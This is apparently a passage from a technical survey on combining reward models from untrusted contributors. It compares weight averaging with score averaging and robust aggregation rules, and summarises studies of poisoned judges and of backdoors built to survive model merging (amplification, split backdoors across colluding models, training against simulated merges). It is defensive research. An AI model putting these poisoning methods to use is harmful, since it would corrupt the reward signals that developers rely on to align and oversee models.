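The derivation assumes that features don't interact, that the model is nearly linear, and that each run either learns a feature completely or misses it. It also assumes that everyone trains honestly on the same data. Someone merging contributed models can't count on any of these assumptions, and the difference between 0.2 and 0.04 can disappear in at least two ways.

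First, the shared base model may already detect the feature. A pre-trained language model can recognise a recommendation, a well-known brand or an angry user. In that case $a_k = 1$ in all five models, and the attacker only has to change the read-out. The weight-averaged model then gives the feature a weight of $1 \times \tfrac{1}{5} = 0.2$, the same as averaging scores. This departs from the original derivation, where a model learns both layers or neither. If the argument holds for real networks, weight averaging gives extra protection mainly against unusual triggers that the base model doesn't already detect. It would help less against a biased preference about something familiar, or a trigger that occurs naturally.

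The other problem is that nothing forces a dishonest contributor to use a strength of 1. Suppose only the fifth model has the feature, with both layers at strength $s$. The weight of the feature in the merged score is then

$$\frac{s^2}{M} \;\text{ with averaged scores}, \qquad \frac{s}{M}\times\frac{s}{M} = \frac{s^2}{M^2} \;\text{ with averaged weights}$$

With five models, the feature reaches the full weight of 1 at $s = \sqrt{5}$, about 2.2, if the merger averages scores, and at $s = 5$ if it averages weights. Extra layers don't help, because $(s/M)^L$ also reaches 1 at $s = M$. So weight averaging raises the attacker's costs without setting a limit, much as score averaging does. The scaled-up model would respond to its own feature 25 times as strongly as an honest model responds to one of its features, which a merger could notice, but only by testing an input that contains the feature.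 (Attackers who prepare for merging also have subtler methods than this.)

Forgetting rare features has a drawback even when there is no attacker. In WARM, all the runs used the same data, so something that only one run had learned was probably noise. When contributors have different data, something that only one contributor's model has learned may be the reason for including that contributor. If one of five contributors employed doctors, the influence of their judgements about dosage would shrink from 0.2 to 0.04, just as the advertising's would.

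### What merging did to two poisoned judges

In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested merging on judges with real backdoors. Judges are language models fine-tuned to assess other models' answers. They do much the same job as reward models but give their verdicts as text. A point-wise judge writes a short comment and a grade from 1 to 5, while a pair-wise judge picks the better of two answers.

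The attacker in this study wants its own chatbot to win an evaluation. It trains the chatbot to include a trigger in every answer, and poisons the judge's training data so that the judge rewards the trigger. Tong and colleagues gave the attacker three levels of access:

- With minimal access, the attacker can put the trigger into text but can't choose the labels, like someone who plants web pages and hopes that a developer will collect them.
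- Partial access adds control of the labels, as a malicious annotator would have.
- Full access also lets the attacker choose which examples to poison. This is the position of someone who distributes a finished model, and so of a contributor who sends a reward model.

Judges were fine-tuned from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with 10% of the data poisoned, then tested on a chatbot's answers to 80 prompts. With a rare word as the trigger, the average grade rose from 1.31 to 2.33 under minimal access, from 1.35 to 2.96 under partial access, and from 1.51 to 4.90 under full access. Under full access, poisoning 1% of the data was enough to make the judge give the top grade to more than three quarters of the answers.

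Under full access, triggers based on writing style or sentence structure also worked on the point-wise judge, which gave top grades to 62.5% and 87.5% of the answers, respectively. They failed on the pair-wise judge. Across all the point-wise attacks, the judges' agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers fell by an average of 2.6 percentage points, but the drop varied a lot between attacks. The same kind of poisoning raised the share of unsafe prompts that a safety filter passed from 45% to 83%.

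As a defence, Tong and colleagues equally averaged the weights of a point-wise and a pair-wise judge, which developers already do to get one model that can do both jobs. Both judges were poisoned and came from the same base model. The table gives the attack success rate with the rare-word trigger. This is the share of the attacker's answers that got the top grade from the point-wise judge or won the pair-wise judge's comparison.

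| Attacker's access | Point-wise, clean | Point-wise, poisoned | Point-wise, merged | Pair-wise, clean | Pair-wise, poisoned | Pair-wise, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 18.8% | 31.2% | 46.2% |
| Partial | 0% | 25.0% | 0% | 27.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Full | 0% | 93.8% | 0% | 22.5% | 95.0% | 58.8% |

In the point-wise setting under full access, the attack's success rate fell from 93.8% to zero, the average grade went back from 4.90 to 1.62, and agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers rose from 45.0% to 53.8%. The other defences did less well. Showing the judge five worked examples lowered the success rate only to 75%. Further training on clean data lowered it to 6.25%, but whoever merges the models would need to have such data. One detector that looks for out-of-place words flagged 94% of the triggered answers, but also 82.5% of the clean ones.

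Merging was much less effective in pair-wise comparisons than in the headline result, where it cut attack success to near zero. Under full access, the merged judge still preferred the attacker's chatbot in 58.8% of comparisons, more than twice as often as a clean judge. Under minimal access, merging made the results worse.

It is also unclear why merging worked when both judges were poisoned. Tong and colleagues suggest that halving each model's contribution dilutes the backdoor, but the earlier finding they rely on covers only merges with one bad model. If both judges had learned the same feature, there would be no dilution under the simplified model above. The judges may have learned different responses to the trigger, one writing a top grade and the other naming a winner, so that only one judge contributed to each response. Merging two poisoned judges of the same kind would test this,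 but Tong and colleagues didn't report doing so.

The attack's success rate of zero after merging is encouraging evidence about ordinary poisoning, where the attacker hasn't prepared for a merge. But it only means that no answer got the top grade. The trigger could still earn a small bonus, which policy training can amplify, and nobody trained a policy on the merged judge.

### What separate scores make possible

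Keeping the reward models separate helps someone who doesn't trust all of the contributors. It lets contributors use different base models, which makes their reward models less likely to share one base model's blind spots.

Combining scores also lets the merger see when the models disagree. Suppose the five models in the running example score an answer 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. The average is 1, the same as if all five had given it a 1, but the separate scores show that one contributor accounts for the whole result. A model with merged weights returns only one number, so the merger can't tell the two cases apart.

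Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, turn this into a simple measure. They train three reward models that differ only in their random starting values and the order of their data, and take the largest gap between any two scores:

$$u(x,y) = \max_{i,j}\big(r_i(x,y) - r_j(x,y)\big)$$

A large gap between the models' scores suggests that the models can't judge the answer reliably, so the developer can discard the answer or lower its reward. Lou and colleagues report that scores with low disagreement were more reliable and led to better policies. If a contributor is untrusted, checking for disagreement would catch a crude bonus, but the contributor could also get answers it dislikes discarded by giving them absurd scores.

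Separate scores also let the merger use a rule other than the average for each answer, such as the median, which a single extreme score can't shift very far once all the models are on a common scale. The merger can't apply such a rule after averaging the weights and discarding the original models. With honest models there may be little to gain from this. Ramé and colleagues cite evidence from Eisenstein and colleagues that a plain average often does about as well as more complicated rules, though that evidence comes from models with no attacker among them.

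Combining scores takes more computing power than merging weights because all $M$ models have to run. Five 7-billion-parameter models take about 70 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, compared with 14 for one. The total computing power for training rises less than fivefold, because generating answers and updating the policy take the same amount as before.

Someone who lacks the compute to score every answer with every contributed model could train the policy on the weight average and score only a random sample of answers with all the models. With five models and a 2% sample, this adds about 10% to the compute used for scoring. It doesn't protect the answers outside the sample, but a policy that is learning a planted preference will produce more and more answers that reflect the preference, so some should eventually appear in the sample.

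### Rules that change each contributor's weight

Someone who combines separate scores doesn't have to weight them equally. Researchers have mostly studied unequal weights as a question of fairness, because an average can neglect groups whose preferences differ from the majority's. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared four rules for combining rewards on international survey data, with each country acting as a contributor. A 2-billion-parameter policy predicted how people would answer, and each country returned a reward for how well the prediction matched its own population. The server combined these rewards by taking the average, the minimum, the maximum, or an adaptive average that gives more weight to countries whose rewards have been low so far.

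The choice of rule often made little difference. In one task, the policy predicted the share of people choosing each answer, and the reward measured the distance between the predicted and true distributions. For the worst-served country, that distance was 0.06 under three of the rules and 0.07 under the maximum rule. In a task about ranking the answers, switching from a plain average to adaptive weights raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.61 but lowered the worst-served country's score from 0.47 to 0.45. Srewa and colleagues note that the countries in this survey may be unusually easy to satisfy together.

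A later version of the adaptive rule, *APPA*, did better. Across two survey datasets and three model families, it improved the result for the worst-served group by up to 28% over plain averaging, usually with a better overall average than the minimum rule. It keeps a running average $h_g$ of the rewards, between 0 and 1, that each group $g$ has returned, and sets the weights by

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/0.1}}$$

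The combined reward is the logarithm of the average of $e^{\alpha_g r_g}$ over all groups, so it depends mostly on the groups with large weights. When all the groups return almost the same rewards, the server uses a plain average instead.

None of the reported tests of either scheme included a dishonest group, which could exploit the formula because lower reported rewards earn a group more weight. Suppose four groups have average rewards of 0.8 and the fifth reports 0.6. The fifth group's weight is then $e^4/(e^4 + 4e^2)$, or about 65%, compared with 20% in a plain average. If it reports close to zero on nearly everything, its weight is over 99%. A contributor could therefore give almost every answer a low score and reserve high scores for the ones it wants to promote. The server can't distinguish such a contributor from a minority that really is badly served by looking at the returned numbers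 alone.

Taking the minimum score has a related weakness. One contributor can't raise an answer's combined score alone, but its model can give zero to every answer that doesn't recommend its product, so that only answers that do can score above zero. Under the maximum, one high score is enough to promote an answer directly.

Taking each score from a single model, as the router that Lu and colleagues propose usually does, is even riskier. UMM-RM offers some indirect evidence for this. Fu and Xue build a reward model with eight internal sub-networks, or experts, and a router that activates a few of them for each word or word fragment. After training, they average the experts' weights into one ordinary network. In tests on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, policies trained on the merged version reached higher quality than those trained on the routed version when four or six experts were active.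 Fu and Xue attribute this to the policy exploiting the errors of individual experts.

Their merged model also gave better results than a WARM-style average of three reward models and score averages of four, though its advantage over a plain score average was small. In direct comparisons of the finished policies, the version with six active experts won 22.0%, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. Someone who receives finished models can't use this method, because one party has to train all the experts together. It suits a merger who holds the pooled preference data, but any poison in that data can reach every expert.

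Separate scores seem the better default when the developer merging the models can't vouch for the contributors. Weight averaging may suppress an isolated feature more strongly, but it may not protect against familiar features, and a contributor can overcome it by scaling up its model's weights. With separate scores, the developer can at least limit each score and see which contributor made the limit necessary.

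| Option | Models it accepts | Reward models run per answer | What one dishonest contributor in five can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | Same architecture and starting model | 1 | Add a feature at 0.04 to 0.2 of full weight in the simplified model, or more by scaling it up |
| Score averaging | Any | 5 | Add a feature at 0.2 of full weight, or more if nothing limits its scores |
| Minimum score | Any, on a common scale | 5 | Veto any answer, and so favour the answers it spares |
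| Maximum score | Any, on a common scale | 5 | Promote any answer |
| Adaptive weights, as in APPA | Any that return rewards between 0 and 1 | 5, run by the contributors | Gain most of the weight by reporting low rewards |
| Routing each answer to one model | Any | 1, plus the router | Decide the whole reward for answers sent to its model |
| Merged experts, as in UMM-RM | None; the merger trains the model on pooled data | 1 | Poison its share of the data, which can affect every expert |

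## Poison built to survive merging

Merging nearly removed one of the backdoors that Tong and colleagues tested, but their attacker hadn't prepared for a merge. Since 2024, several groups have studied attackers who expect someone to average their model with others, and most of these attacks survive merging. All the experiments merge weights rather than scores and use classifiers or language models that write text, so the results don't transfer directly to reward models.

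### Why ordinary backdoors fade

In a plain average of five models, each task vector has a coefficient of 0.2. An ordinary attacker trains a backdoor to work at a coefficient of 1, which doesn't ensure that it works at 0.2.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, merged a backdoored image classifier with clean ones and varied the backdoored classifier's coefficient between 0 and 1. These classifiers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and choose the class whose description has the most similar features. At 1, all the pictures with the trigger had similar features, which the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class. As the coefficient fell, each picture's features moved steadily back towards those of its real content, and at 0 the trigger had no effect.

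A rough calculation shows why the backdoor seems to disappear. Let $m(c)$ be the margin by which the merged model prefers the attacker's outcome on a triggered input, when the attacker's task vector has coefficient $c$. If the margin moves in a straight line between its two extremes, then

$$m(c) = (1-c)\,m(0) + c\,m(1)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the attacker's preferred outcome 5 points below the alternative without the attacker's contribution, and 5 points above it with the poison at full strength. At a merging coefficient of 0.2, the difference is $0.8 \times (-5) + 0.2 \times 5 = -3$, so the model behaves normally. The backdoor takes effect only when the coefficient is above 0.5.

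An attacker who expects the merge can make the poison stronger. In this example, the backdoor works at a coefficient of 0.2 once $m(1)$ exceeds 20. The attacker can also raise $m(0)$ by looking for a trigger that already makes clean models respond the way the attacker wants. If $m(0)$ and $m(1)$ are both positive, the margin is positive at every coefficient from 0 to 1, so the person merging the models can't remove the backdoor by choosing a smaller coefficient.

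In practice, the other contributors' changes rarely disturb the backdoor. Zhang, Chi and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.042 between task vectors for different tasks, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Honest training for an unrelated task therefore changes the model in directions that overlap little with the backdoor's.

### Attacks on merged image classifiers

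In the BadMerging attack, the attacker tunes the trigger on the public base model, then trains its own model to respond to the trigger both when that model's changes are applied at full strength and when they are scaled down. In the main tests, Zhang, Chi and colleagues merged six classifiers, one of them malicious, each built for a different task such as recognising car models or satellite images.

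Four ordinary backdoors succeeded 89% to 100% of the time before merging. Afterwards, three stayed below 9% under all five merging methods. The fourth, which also tunes its trigger, reached 28% in one case, although the BadMerging paper's introduction puts all existing attacks below 20%. The BadMerging attack succeeded 97% to 100% of the time after merging, and the merged model's accuracy on clean images was 76.4%, compared with 76.5% without the attack. The tuned trigger alone, without any poisoned weights, succeeded 11% to 52% of the time.

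An attacker can target a different task from the one its model is meant for. In one test, an attacker who contributed a classifier for everyday objects made the merged model read other traffic signs as stop signs in 93% to 99% of cases. The attacker needed a few pictures of stop signs, but none of the other contributor's data. Likewise, a reward model advertised for judging code may also affect the merged model's scores for other tasks.

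Adding benign models weakened the attack only a little. As the merge grew from two models to eight, the attack's success rate on the attacker's own task fell from 100% to 92.5%. One malicious model could also carry 15 backdoors at once, with an average success rate of 96.5%.

BadMerging assumes an attacker that can retrain all of a model's parameters. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoBAM*, considered an attacker with only enough compute for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a lighter kind of fine-tuning that learns a small correction to each large weight matrix. In their merges of six classifiers, BadMerging's success on the attacker's task fell from 98.6% with full fine-tuning to between 47% and 59% with LoRA. They think this is because LoRA changes the weights so little. The malicious model's distance from the base model was 129 with full fine-tuning and between 4 and 8 with LoRA.

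LoBAM makes up for this by amplifying the backdoor. The attacker trains a clean model and a poisoned one, and enlarges only the difference between them, which consists mostly of the backdoor. The attack succeeded 95% to 100% of the time with three merging methods, and 71% to 90% with a fourth that learns a separate coefficient for each contribution. Enlarging the whole poisoned model instead soon pushed the success rate below 1%.

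With moderate amplification, the malicious model was about as far from the base model as the honest ones, so its distance didn't expose it. But the honest contributors in that comparison had used full fine-tuning. If they had used LoRA too, their models would probably have been at a distance of less than 10, and an amplified model at 35 or more would have stood out. Asking every contributor for LoRA updates of the same rank might therefore make this attack easier to notice. It wouldn't weaken the attack, which succeeded at least 98% of the time when the honest contributors used LoRA.

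### Attacks on merged language models

In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged three copies of the language model Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned on a task with short answers, such as spotting hate speech. The attacker wanted the merged model to answer every triggered prompt with the same word.

An ordinary backdoor succeeded 100% of the time before merging and 0% afterwards, under all four merging methods. BadMerging failed even before the merge. LoBAM failed after merging at lower amplification and succeeded every time at higher amplification. In both cases the submitted model scored 6% or less on its intended task, so the simplest quality check would have caught it.

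Merge Hijacking finds a weight change that produces the backdoor across several tasks, enlarges that change, and then retrains the model to do its advertised task well. The attack succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on Llama. After the merge, accuracy on the advertised task was 74.4%, compared with 77.8% for a clean merge.

The attack's success rate stayed at 100% as the number of merged models rose from two to six. The attacker's share of the merge mattered more. The attack mostly failed at very low shares, but its success rate was still high at 0.2. When Yuan and colleagues included two malicious models with different triggers in one merge, both backdoors worked, so independent attackers can't be relied on to cancel each other out.

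### Contributions that are harmless alone

These attacks all put the whole backdoor into one model, where someone who checks the models carefully before merging might find it. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, USENIX Security) describes an attack that splits the backdoor between models. The attacker trains several models together so that the trigger has no effect on any of them alone but activates the backdoor once they are merged. The attacker must control more than one contribution, either by colluding with another contributor or by submitting under two names.

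Wang and colleagues tested image classifiers, text classifiers and language models on 12 datasets. The trigger worked no more often than random guessing before merging, and nearly 100% of the time afterwards. Existing detection methods mostly found nothing wrong with the separate models. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for safety training, in which language models that behave well individually become severely misaligned once merged.

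The two-layer model used earlier to explain WARM, in which model $k$ detects a feature with strength $a_k$ and adds it to the score with strength $b_k$, suggests how this is possible. Let one of the attacker's models have only the detector, with $a_1 = s$ and $b_1 = 0$, and let the other have only the second part, with $a_2 = 0$ and $b_2 = s$. The honest models have neither. Each malicious model multiplies something by zero, so the feature doesn't affect its score. The merged feature weight is then

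$$\frac{s \times 0 + 0 \times s}{M} = 0 \;\text{ with averaged scores}, \qquad \frac{s}{M} \times \frac{s}{M} = \frac{s^2}{M^2} \;\text{ with averaged weights}$$

With five models and $s = 5$, averaging the weights gives the feature its full weight of 1.

Averaging scores instead of weights rules this attack out, and not only in the simplified model. If two reward models each give an answer no bonus, the average of their scores contains no bonus either. This is a strong reason to keep the models separate when the contributors are strangers. Anyone who averages weights needs to test the merged model as well as each submission, and to check whether any two submissions come from the same party.

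### Training against simulated merges

RogueMerge, the attack by Zhang, He and colleagues whose threat model appeared earlier, is the most thorough of these attempts. They argue that language models are harder to attack through a merge than classifiers. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so a small change in its weights seldom changes the result. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If the merge changes an early token, the rest of the planted answer can go wrong too.

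To make the poison survive merging, the attacker repeatedly simulates a merge during training. Each simulation draws a random coefficient and adds the small change to the weights that would weaken the attack most. This change stands in for whatever the other contributors might submit. A model that still misbehaves in these simulations usually misbehaves in a real merge too.

Zhang, He and colleagues tested more than 170 merged models. Each merge combined four models, except in the tests on jailbreaking (using prompts to get past a model's safety training), where they added a fifth, safety-trained model to make the attack harder. With Llama 3 8B, backdoors built to survive merging succeeded 96% to 100% of the time across six merging methods. The success rate of a backdoor trained in the ordinary way fell from 100% to 0% after merging.

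Merge Hijacking also scored 0% on backdoors here, which contradicts the 92% to 100% that Yuan and colleagues reported. Both groups used Llama 3 8B, so the difficulty of generating text can't be the whole explanation. Yuan and colleagues trained each model on 500 examples and planted a one-word answer, while RogueMerge used 20,000 examples and a web address. Perhaps a backdoor survives more easily when the models differ only slightly from their base, but nobody seems to have tested this.

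In the jailbreaking tests, the malicious contribution was meant to make the merged model comply with jailbreaking prompts. Averaged over four merging methods, the merged model complied with 77% of prompts similar to those in the attacker's training and 68% of other prompts, compared with 2% and 27% for clean merges.

- *More models.* As the number of merged tasks grew to five, jailbreaking success fell from 88% to 63.8%.
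- *Smaller coefficients.* Success fell slightly as the attacker's coefficient went from 0.4 to 0.25, the full range tested.
- *Larger coefficients for the honest models.* Raising these from 0.3 to between 0.4 and 0.5, with the attacker's held fixed, lowered backdoor success from 99.3% to 85.5% and jailbreaking success from 69.8% to 65.8%.
- *DELLA.* This merging method randomly drops part of each task vector, with small changes more likely to go. It lowered jailbreaking success to 54% on familiar prompts and 61% on others. The other three methods in the main comparison gave 76% to 92% and 68% to 72%.

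DELLA isn't a general defence, though. RogueMerge's backdoors still succeeded 100% of the time with DELLA, and LoBAM's succeeded more often with it than with any of the other three methods.

Zhang, He and colleagues didn't test coefficients such as 0.1 because people who merge specialist models rarely use them, as each specialist would contribute too little. This gap matters for reward models because a plain average of ten uses a coefficient of 0.1, and an average of five uses 0.2, which is also below the tested range. Yuan and colleagues' result at a share of 0.2 suggests that an attack can survive at that level. With ten or more contributors, there is little evidence from language models on whether an attack would survive.

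Someone merging models can't rely on quality tests to keep such a contribution out. In the main comparison, every merge that included RogueMerge's malicious model did better on ordinary tasks than the corresponding clean merge, because the attacker had also trained the model to stay useful under simulated merging. RogueMerge also withstood most of the defences that Zhang, He and colleagues tried.

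| Attack | Models | Merged at a time | Ordinary backdoor after merging | Prepared attack after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging | Image classifiers | 6 | 0–28% | 97–100% |
| LoBAM | Image classifiers, attacker limited to LoRA | 6 | Under 4% | 71–100% |
| Merge Hijacking | Language models, mostly short answers | 3 | 0% | 92–100% |
| Split backdoor (USENIX Security 2025) | Image classifiers, text classifiers and language models | 2 or more | Not applicable | Nearly 100% |
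| RogueMerge, backdoors only | Language models | 4 | 0% | 96–100% |

### What carries over to reward models

A reward model gives a finished answer a single score, so it generates no chain of words that a merge could disturb. In this respect it is more like an image classifier than a chatbot. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) treats a backdoored reward model as a classifier that picks the better of two answers and changes its pick when one contains the trigger. If RogueMerge's explanation is right, an attacker should need less preparation to get a backdoor through a merge of reward models than through a merge of chatbots.

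A reward model is also an easier target than a classifier. A backdoor in a classifier succeeds only if it changes the final choice, so a success rate of 0% can hide a large shift in the underlying scores. With a reward model, the policy trains on the scores themselves, so the shift can affect its behavior. Suppose the honest models give the same score whether or not an answer recommends the investment product, so $m(0) = 0$, and the poisoned model adds 5 points for a recommendation when the trigger is present. At a coefficient of 0.2, the straight-line formula leaves a bonus of 1 point, which in the earlier calculation was enough to raise the probability of a recommendation from 0.1% to about 96%.

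Weight averaging may shrink the bonus further. If only 4% of it survives, as in the two-layer example, the merged model adds 0.2 points and the probability rises to 0.7%. Even an unprepared backdoor could therefore keep some effect in a merged reward model, so the zeros in the table's fourth column don't show that merging removes it completely.

Most of the experiments above merge models for different tasks, whose task vectors barely interact. Reward models for one assistant, however, share a task and learn to judge many of the same features. Honest contributions could therefore directly counteract a planted preference for harmful answers, though they could do little against a planted preference for a brand.

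The best available evidence on this point comes from a separate set of tests in BadMerging, where Zhang, Chi and colleagues took a plain average of image classifiers trained for the same task. As they added models, the success rate of ordinary backdoors soon dropped to zero, but BadMerging's stayed above 90%. Sharing a task therefore doesn't seem to give much protection in itself. However, nothing in the honest classifiers' training worked against the trigger, so the result is better evidence about neutral targets than about preferences that honest reward models would oppose.

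A shared task may help the attacker, which can train its own substitutes for the honest models on public preference data and test its poisoned model against them. But the benefit may be small. When Zhang, Chi and colleagues merged models trained on different tasks, giving the attacker the other contributors' actual task vectors raised its success rate only from 98.1% to 100%.

The choice of trigger is a more serious problem for the attacker. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, a rare word worked every time after merging, a whole sentence about 87% of the time and a grammatical pattern about 78%. BadMerging depends on a tuned image patch, and the closest equivalent in text would probably be an odd string of characters. But odd strings are unlikely to appear in prompts chosen by whoever merges the models. So the triggers that best survive merging are the ones least likely to reach the policy, unless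 the policy can write them into its own answers.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that poisons one of several reward models, merges them and trains a policy on the result. Rando and Tramèr didn't merge their reward models, Tong and colleagues didn't train a policy, and the studies of prepared attacks neither merged reward models nor trained a policy on them. It is therefore unknown whether poison that survives merging is strong enough to change the policy.

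A team that merges reward models could run a small in-house test before accepting outside contributions. It would train five reward models from one small base, poison one of them in a way designed to survive merging, and train one policy on the averaged weights and another on the averaged scores. It would then compare these policies with ones trained on the four honest models alone, because the merged reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs would probably look normal even with the poisoned model included.

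## Choosing a robust aggregation rule

A robust aggregation rule limits the effect of a few malicious contributions, whereas averaging only makes an attack harder. Most of these rules come from distributed machine learning, where many computers send updates to one shared model and some, called *Byzantine*, may send anything. Researchers compare rules partly by the breakdown point, which is the largest share of malicious contributions a rule can tolerate before they can move its output without limit.

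Below, $n$ is the number of contributors and $f$ is the number of attackers that the merging method is meant to withstand. Suppose five reward models score one answer. The four honest models give it 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, an average of 1.025, and the attacker's model gives it 9.0.

### Mean, median and trimmed mean

The plain mean of the five scores is 2.62. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no fixed weighted average withstands even one attacker. An attacker that knows the other contributions can choose its own to produce any output, so the mean's breakdown point is zero. To bring the mean of five scores to a target $U$, it submits $5U$ minus the sum of the other four. A merged score of 9 takes a submission of 40.9.

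The median is the middle value, here 1.1, and it would still be 1.1 if the attacker reported 9,000. As long as fewer than half of the contributors are malicious, the median can't fall outside the range of the honest values, but it can still be wrong within that range. *Fall of Empires* (2019) shows how easily this happens with an example in which the honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two malicious values are far below them. The median is then −0.1, while the honest average is +0.1.

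The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define it for a trimmed share $\beta$ below one half:

$$\mathrm{trmean}_\beta = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n} \sum_{x \in U} x$$

Here $U$ contains the values that remain after removing a share $\beta$ from each end. With $\beta = 0.2$ and five scores, removing the highest and lowest leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.13. This also removes the honest 0.7, because the attacker's score could be at either end.

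The trimmed mean has a breakdown point of $\beta$, the fraction of values trimmed from each end, so whoever merges the models has to guess the number of attackers in advance. If a second attacker replaces the 1.3 with another 9.0, trimming one value from each end leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0, which average 3.7, while the median of all the values stays at 1.1.

For a list of numbers, such as a model's parameters, Yin and colleagues apply either rule to each position separately. They also show how much accuracy this costs. Let each of $n$ contributors hold $N$ examples from the same source, and let a share $\alpha$ of the contributors be malicious. For a well-behaved (strongly convex) loss, no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

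$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

The first term represents the damage attackers can do. It shrinks as contributors get more data, because honest results then lie closer together and a malicious result must be closer to them to avoid standing out. Yin and colleagues show that the trimmed mean reaches this rate and that the median adds a term of order $1/N$. Contributors with different preferences don't fit the assumption, since more data won't bring their results together.

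### The geometric median

The geometric median treats each contribution as a single point and finds the place with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\mathrm{GM} = \arg\min_z \sum_k \alpha_k \,\|z - w_k\|$$

With single numbers and equal weights $\alpha_k$ this is the ordinary median, so it also gives 1.1 in the example. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, use it to combine whole sets of model parameters. If attackers hold a share $\theta$ of the total weight, then for any reference point the geometric median is at most

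$$\frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}$$

times as far away as the farthest honest contribution. The factor is 2.7 when one contributor in five is malicious and 6 when two in five are, and it grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches one half.

The limit is half of the total weight rather than half of the contributors. If the weights follow how much data each contributor claims to have, one party can pass the limit by exaggerating, which equal weights prevent.

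To compute the geometric median, the merger repeatedly averages the contributions, weighting each in inverse proportion to its distance from the previous result. Because every step is an average, the method works with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined result to the server. The parameter-by-parameter median and Krum require access to the individual contributions. Pillutla and colleagues report that the geometric median needs about three times as much communication as a plain average. Their guarantee assumes that attackers send bad parameters but otherwise follow the protocol.

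### Krum and its relatives

Blanchard and colleagues wanted a rule that picks the contribution closest to the others. The obvious rule, picking the one with the smallest total squared distance to the others, fails when two attackers cooperate. One submits a contribution far from the rest, which pulls the mean of the whole set towards it, and the other submits that mean, which the rule then selects.

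Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, avoids this by ignoring distant contributions. Each contribution gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \|V_i - V_j\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other contributions nearest to $V_i$. Krum returns the contribution with the lowest score. With $n=5$ and $f=1$, each one is compared with its two nearest neighbours:

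| Contribution | Two nearest | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 1.1, and either 0.7 or 1.3 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.3 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.13 |
| 9.0 | 1.3 and 1.1 | 121.70 |

Krum picks 1.1. Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires $n \ge 2f+3$, where $n$ is the number of contributors and $f$ the number of attackers, so it allows no attackers among three contributors, one among five and two among seven. With three contributors and $f=1$, the formula has no distances to add, so every score is zero and the tie-break determines the choice. The tolerated share approaches one half only in large groups, such as 48 attackers among 100 contributors.

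*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a version that ignores one fewer of the far contributions. This relaxes the condition, so the bound holds whenever attackers are a minority. If one in five contributors is an attacker, the squared distance between the output and the honest average is at most 8 times the average squared distance between the honest contributions and that average.

Multi-Krum picks $m$ contributions and averages them. Blanchard and colleagues pick them by running Krum, removing the winner and repeating, and their proof then requires $n - m > 2f+2$. Averaging three contributions while tolerating one attacker therefore takes at least eight contributors. A version that needs less computation scores each contribution once and averages the best $m$, which gives 1.13 in the example with $m=3$, but Blanchard and colleagues left its proof open. A NIPS reviewer of the Krum paper objected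 that setting $m = n-f$, as one experiment did, assumes the merger knows the number of attackers.

Minimum-diameter averaging searches every group of $n-f$ contributions for the one whose two most distant members are closest together, then averages that group. In the example, this leaves out 9.0 and gives 1.025, the same as the honest average. The computation grows exponentially, so Blanchard and colleagues, who had large clusters of machines in mind, dismissed this kind of search. Merging reward models usually involves few parties, which keeps the search manageable. There are 5 groups to check with one attacker in five contributors, 45 with two in ten, and 15,504 with five in twenty, and the checks in each case use a single table of pairwise distances.

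### Norm clipping

Norm clipping leaves every contribution in the average but shortens the long ones. With a limit $C$ on the length of a task vector,

$$\tau_k \;\leftarrow\; \tau_k \cdot \min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\|\tau_k\|}\Big)$$

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) credits the method to a 2019 paper by Sun and colleagues. Applied to scores, it caps each one at $C$. With $C=2$, the attacker's 9.0 becomes 2.0 and the average is 1.22.

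Clipping limits amplification, so $f$ attackers together can't move the average by more than $fC/n$. It doesn't stop malicious contributions of ordinary size, such as LoBAM's moderately amplified models, which were no farther from the base model than the honest ones.

A refinement called centred clipping limits how far each contribution can be from a guess at the honest average. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) calls it impractical because whoever merges the models needs a good first guess and must know how much honest contributions vary. The proof for centred clipping also holds only when no more than about one in ten contributors is an attacker.

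| Rule | Breakdown point | What the merger must set | Computation for $n$ lists of $d$ numbers | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | Nothing | $nd$ | 2.62 |
| Median | Just under half | Nothing | $nd\log n$ | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | The trimmed share $\beta$ | $\beta$ | $nd\log n$ | 1.13 |
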